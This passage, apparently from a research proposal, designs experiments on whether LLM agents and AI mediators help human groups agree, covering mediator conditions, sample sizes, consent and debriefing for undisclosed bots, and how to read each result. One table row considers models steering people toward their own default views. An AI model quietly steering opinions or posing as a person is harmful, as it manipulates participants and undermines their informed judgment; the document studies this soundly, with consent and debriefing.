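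Keeping the same 25 people for all eight rounds would reduce the number of participants the most, cutting the people-only arm to 575. It would also show whether people with an earlier answer to defend are harder to persuade. But people leave long experiments. In Parisi and colleagues' second study, 796 people started and 675 finished in complete groups, because the researchers excluded any group that lost a member. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving, 86% of groups of three would stay complete, but only 28% of networks of 25 would. Researchers running the longer experiment would therefore have to replace people who leave instead of discarding their networks.

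### Human and AI mediators

Appointed mediators need a different experiment, because the main uncertainty about the Habermas Machine is whether its procedure or its AI brought people together. Crossing the two would give four conditions:

| | A person does the writing | An LLM does the writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediated** | Writes a group statement and revises it after critiques | Does the same |
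| **Unmediated** | Edits each member's opinion for clarity and passes it on | Does the same |

Members in all four conditions write opinions, read texts of similar length, write critiques and read a second version. In the unmediated conditions, nobody proposes common ground. Unlike in Tessler and colleagues' comparisons, each group is randomly assigned to one condition, and members see texts from only one kind of writer.

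If mediation explains the convergence, groups in the two mediated conditions should do better, whether a human or an LLM does the writing. If language models are better at expressing what people mean, groups with an LLM should do better even without a group statement. If LLMs are better than humans at mediation in particular, their advantage should appear mainly in the mediated conditions.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) comes close to a fair comparison of human and AI mediators. In a role-played dispute between a buyer and a seller, people were randomly assigned a human mediator, an AI mediator or none. Both kinds of mediator received almost the same instructions and could see both sides' priorities. The AI was better at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs. But GPT-4o always played the buyer, so the experiment cannot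 show whether a mediator brings two people closer together. The human mediators were also novices, and a study comparing AI with good human mediation should hire professionals.

An LLM writes in seconds, so the software should also delay its text until a person would have finished. The Habermas Machine also uses a simulated election to choose among many drafts. To compare only the writers, the researchers could have three people and three copies of the LLM each write a draft, then use the same election to choose a draft in both conditions.

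Tessler and colleagues' published standard errors imply that changes in group agreement have a standard deviation of about 33 points per discussion. Detecting an 8-point effect of mediation would therefore take about 270 discussions with mediation and 270 without. If groups of five each discuss three questions, that means 180 groups, or 900 people, plus the human writers. Detecting a 4-point difference between human and AI writers would take four times as many discussions. These figures assume that a group's three discussions are independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.

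### Consent and debriefing

If people know which statements an AI wrote, they may respond to the label instead of the text. But people also have an interest in knowing when researchers are using AI to influence them. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021) describes an experiment that prioritized the first concern. The researchers wanted to observe how people adapt without knowing they are playing with bots, so players learned about the bots only at the end of the session.

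*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes a better compromise. Everyone, including people assigned to all-human discussions, learned during the consent process that AI agents might take part. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they thought any of the others had been AI. Chen and colleagues gave their players a similar warning.

A general warning could make people suspicious of one another's statements, but it would do so equally in every arm, so comparisons between arms would remain fair. The researchers can then vary whether agents' statements carry an AI label, but they should never put that label on a person's text. Labels may not matter much, since Shirado and Christakis found that their bots still increased cooperation when people knew which neighbours were bots.

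After the grid experiment, researchers should tell each participant which of the statements they read came from an agent, a bot or a person with special instructions, and let them withdraw their data. Hale and Gratch did a similar debriefing, telling people whether the mediator, as well as the buyer, had been an AI.

The four-week survey makes it hard to decide when to explain the experiment to participants. An immediate explanation could undo the effect the survey is meant to measure, but a delay could leave people with a false belief about, for example, their diet. The researchers could reduce this risk by choosing topics on which a month's delay does little harm, checking the agents' factual claims, and avoiding political topics shortly before an election. At the start, participants would agree to possible further surveys and to a delayed explanation. Everyone would receive the explanation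 on the same day, whether or not they had answered the last survey.

### What each result would mean

The researchers should publish their planned comparisons in advance, including the smallest effect they would consider important. Two arms may differ even if the observed difference is not significant. With 23 networks per arm and a standard deviation of 0.3, an observed difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.17. To conclude that two arms work equally well, the researchers would need 70 networks per arm, which narrows the interval to ±0.10.

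The claim under test is that LLM agents help people agree. In the table, "closer" refers to the people in the scored turns.

| Result | Explanation it supports | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging agents bring people closer than every other arm does, in private as well as in their statements, and the average stays near its starting point | Combined statements or softer wording that responds to the group | Strong support |
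| The same, and the difference remains after the agents leave | As above, with a lasting effect | Strongest support |
| Networks with agents converge in fewer rounds but end no closer than people-only networks | Any mechanism that speeds up a change people would have made anyway | Supports faster agreement, not greater agreement |
| Briefed people do as well as bridging agents, and both do better than people only | Instructions and extra information | Agents help, but people could do the same job |
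| Replayed text does as well as live bridging agents | Facts, softer wording or a ready-made compromise | Text helps, but nothing has to read the discussion |
| Random bots do as well as bridging agents | Noise or copying | Refutes the idea that language models have a special role |
| People move towards the model's side on both topics, and towards opposite sides with models that lean in opposite directions | A shared default | People agree more, but through steering |
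| The effect jumps once agents outnumber the people someone hears from, and private opinions stay the same | An apparent majority | Refutes the claim for private opinion |
| AI mediators and human mediators do equally well, and both do better than the unmediated conditions | The mediation procedure | Mediation helps, whoever does it |
| Polarisation falls only when the score includes the agents' statements | An artefact of the measure | Refutes the claim |
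| People end no closer and converge no sooner than in people-only networks, with intervals narrow enough to exclude an important benefit | None of the mechanisms has a useful effect in this setting | Refutes the claim for these networks |
| People end further apart than in people-only networks | Agents disrupt agreement | Refutes the claim and suggests harm |
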